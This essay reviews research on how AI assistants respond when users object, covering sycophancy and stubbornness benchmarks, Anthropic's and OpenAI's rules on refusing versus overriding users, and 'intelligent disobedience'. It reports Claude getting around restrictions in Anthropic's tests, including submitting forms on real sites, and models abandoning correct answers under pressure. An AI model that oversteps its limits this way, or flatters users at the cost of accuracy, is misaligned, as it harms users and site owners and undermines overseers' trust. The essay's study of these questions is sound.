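The In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, written for general readers, gives psychological reasons why people reject good advice from AI. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, they underestimate the AI, and they trust human judgement more. One of the article's proposals is to let the AI decide alone when it is confident and the person tends to struggle with similar cases. Designers would then need to know in detail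 where the AI and the person each do well.

### Why one rate is not enough

When a user and a chatbot disagree, the chatbot has usually answered first and the user has objected. The chatbot can then keep its answer or change it. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. They usually measure it by sending the model a scripted objection and counting how often it changes its answer.

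These tests measure what the model states, not whose decision takes effect. An assistant that writes "I still think this clause is risky, but here is the version you asked for" has yielded on the decision but kept its assessment. A sycophantic assistant changes its assessment too, so the user gets no warning.

Suppose three models answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A user then objects to every answer.

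| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Pliable | 16 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 16 | 64 |
| Open to correction | 4 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 16 | 88 |

The last two models change the same number of answers, but the objections make one much less accurate and the other more accurate. If we counted only the right answers each model abandoned, the stubborn model would rank first, even though it never corrects a mistake when a user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore defines two rates: how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers no new information, and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

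Objections improve a model's accuracy overall if

(share wrong at first) × (correction rate) > (share right at first) × (abandonment rate)

If a model starts with 80% of its answers right, users' objections improve its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates for small models from the Qwen and Llama families, which abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, objections would improve accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the model's initial answers were right.

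### What current models do when users object

Larger models vary widely in how they respond to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without an objection to subtract the changes a model makes anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. The difference was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 65 when the user mildly questioned the answer. When the user stated an opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points.

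The models' replies suggest why. In response to most of the polite objections, Sonnet usually reworked the problem in writing, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. The same objection can therefore prompt one model to check its answer and push another to agree.

How much a model changes its answer also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite view shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 points, while one who only questioned the answer shifted them by 5. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. Across ten models, the ranking by size of shift under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other.

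Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models with reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem at length. In each conversation, the user pushed the same answer three times. The models almost never gave up well-known facts. On hard logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle, and in 35.5% when they couldn't.

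Many of the concessions that look like weakness under pressure thus come from a lack of knowledge. When a model can't solve a problem, deferring to a confident person can be reasonable, since a real user may have the right answer. This test used questions with known answers and the user was always wrong, so every concession counted as a failure and a model that always ignored the user would have scored perfectly.

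*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that self-correction outweighs sycophancy when models have room to reason. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't adopt a wrong answer in any of the puzzle and algebra conversations that the researchers could grade. When a model can't finish reasoning, self-correction and sycophancy behave like one tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. Training a model to stop giving in to users may therefore make it less likely to correct its own mistakes, unless it also has time to check its answer.

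Reasoning helps less when a question has no answer that can be checked. Yang and colleagues had users press for approval of a personal choice, and the models endorsed it in 77% of conversations. Rates ranged from 39% for Grok 4.3 to over 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Maximum reasoning reduced Sonnet 5's rate from 44% to 25% but left Luna's near 90%.

Models that can solve a problem don't always defend the correct solution when a user disputes it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on correct student work that the student insisted was wrong. The work concerned the forces in a truss, a framework of connected bars. On problems the models had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of all the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions.

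The student in this test also claimed that a professor and the textbook's answer key had a different result. That would be good evidence if true, so a model has to rely on its own check to resist it. The researchers didn't ask the models about correct work in neutral terms, so some of the rejections may have been unrelated to pressure.

The 2025 benchmark SycEval reported sycophancy rates of 57% and 62% on mathematics problems under two versions of its test. These older figures need careful reading because, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, including changes from wrong to right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named a specific answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*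 (2026) uses a narrower measure, the share of right answers that models reversed when users asserted something false. That share ranged from 13% to 27.5% and was 18% for OpenAI's 2025 model o3.

Language models can be too stubborn as well as too sycophantic. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores the two faults separately. In one scenario, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 0 for sycophancy but 0.76 for stubbornness, a fault that a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

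### What developers allow an assistant to do

An assistant that can send messages, change files or spend money may disagree with its user about an action as well as a fact. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to disagree with anyone, including Anthropic. Claude may raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not deceive people, sabotage a task, secretly do worse work, or resist shutdown or retraining. If Anthropic tells Claude to stop an action, Claude should stop, but it may say that it disagrees.

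The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of the business that builds the product, then the user's. Within the limits set by the first two, a model that has a concern should point it out and respect the user's decision. When it works on its own, it should stay within the scope that the user has agreed to. It must not adopt additional goals, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing laws and morals.

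Both companies let the assistant argue with the user but not impose its own decision, much like Rothfuß's negotiating car. Unlike the car, the assistant may also refuse to carry out the user's choice.

Asking takes the user's time, so an assistant can't ask before every step. Anthropic's constitution recommends pausing just before an action that could do serious damage, because a question is most likely to be worth the delay then. Heitzig and Potham's robot similarly asked for one confirmation and then obeyed.

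### Refusing an order and acting against it

An assistant can refuse an instruction, for example by declining to send an email, or act against it, for example by sending a different email or reporting the user to the police. Anthropic permits such refusals but, for now, almost entirely rules out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation.

Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude could be wrong, because it often has only part of the relevant information, can't verify much of what it reads, and may be the target of deception. Many copies of the model run at once, so they can repeat the same mistake in many places. A refusal usually limits the damage from such mistakes, because the user can ask someone else or do the job alone.

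That argument depends on the user having another way to act. For the passenger of a car without a steering wheel, a refusal has nearly the same effect as an override. Stopping can also do harm. An assistant that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, so it is much safer to object before starting.

An assistant can also use refusal to take control, for example by refusing to continue unless the user changes an unrelated plan. Under the constitution, an assistant that refuses should aim to avoid taking part rather than to steer the outcome.

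The hardest objection to limiting a machine to refusal is that sometimes only an override prevents the harm. The fighter jet's collision-avoidance system overrules a pilot who has fainted, and a system that could only refuse orders would let the jet crash. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that never acts against human oversight won't do so even when it would be right to. The company accepts this drawback because people can't yet verify a model's judgement well enough.

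This seems reasonable for a general assistant, because nobody can test one on every situation in which it might decide that its user is doing wrong. The jet's designers, by contrast, could define the danger precisely and test the system against it. The difficulty of testing assistants doesn't justify removing automatic brakes from cars.

### Getting around a restriction

An assistant can also break the rules by trying too hard to do what someone asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data or used tools in ways the restrictions were meant to prevent, and in some cases it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, including some sites that belonged to US government agencies.

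Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In these cases, Claude put completing the task one person had set above a limit set by someone else, such as the owner of a website or the engineers who built its tools. It wasn't resisting the person who set the task, so the cases don't fit easily under insisting or yielding. A restriction is also an instruction, but its author usually isn't in the conversation to object.

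The constitution already states that Claude may report that it can't do a task as specified, and that this is much better than getting around a safeguard. So a published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and developers have to test for it separately. The pushback experiments wouldn't detect this failure, because a user is always present to object. A useful test would give the model a task it can't complete within the rules and record whether it stops, asks or gets around the rules.

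### Intelligent disobedience

Mirsky would allow machines more freedom than these rules do. Mirsky uses the term *intelligent disobedience* for what a guide dog does, and proposes extending it to artificial teammates in proportion to their autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner with a little autonomy might refuse to continue when a small animal is in its path. A surgical robot with more autonomy might pause a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. A warehouse robot with nearly full autonomy might enter a prohibited zone in an emergency.

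The vacuum cleaner only refuses, whereas the warehouse robot breaks a standing restriction, which Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do. Mirsky's scale ranks machines by how much they can do alone, so it doesn't separate refusing from overriding. At the level of mere support, for instance, Mirsky writes that the user decides whether to accept a correction, but the example for that level is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The checker is one of the least autonomous machines on the scale, yet it clearly overrides the user, who may have had a legal reason for the odd wording.

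Mirsky also counts OpenAI's efforts to reduce sycophancy as disobedience, because the model ignores the user's implicit wish for agreement. This is too broad a use of the word. Someone who asks whether a calculation is correct hasn't ordered the model to approve it, and they can still do as they like after an honest "no".

Mirsky's own paper contains some of the best objections to letting models disobey. People already trick language models into ignoring safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If a model is allowed to disobey for good reasons, a user could invent such a reason to make it abandon its safeguards, so Mirsky proposes a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey. The paper also notes that disobedience is easier to get right in navigation, where the goal and the rules are clear, than in surgery, education or mental health, where the machine has to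 infer what people want.

In Hornig's game model, intelligent disobedience is desirable, and an assistant can prevent harm and still reach the human's goal if a safe path exists. But Hornig acknowledges that on a real street, which actions are safe or harmful changes over time, and that AI systems make mistakes.

The guide dog is a better model for an AI assistant that refuses an instruction than for one that takes charge. A dog that won't step off the kerb leaves its handler safe for the moment and able to ask a passer-by for help. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account can disobey in many more ways, some of them hard to undo.

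In Mirsky's most useful example, a guide robot can safely make the next turn its handler requests, but it detects that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. It immediately proposes another route to the same destination, which isn't disobedience in the ordinary sense. The two can then discuss the change on the pavement instead of at the edge of the traffic.
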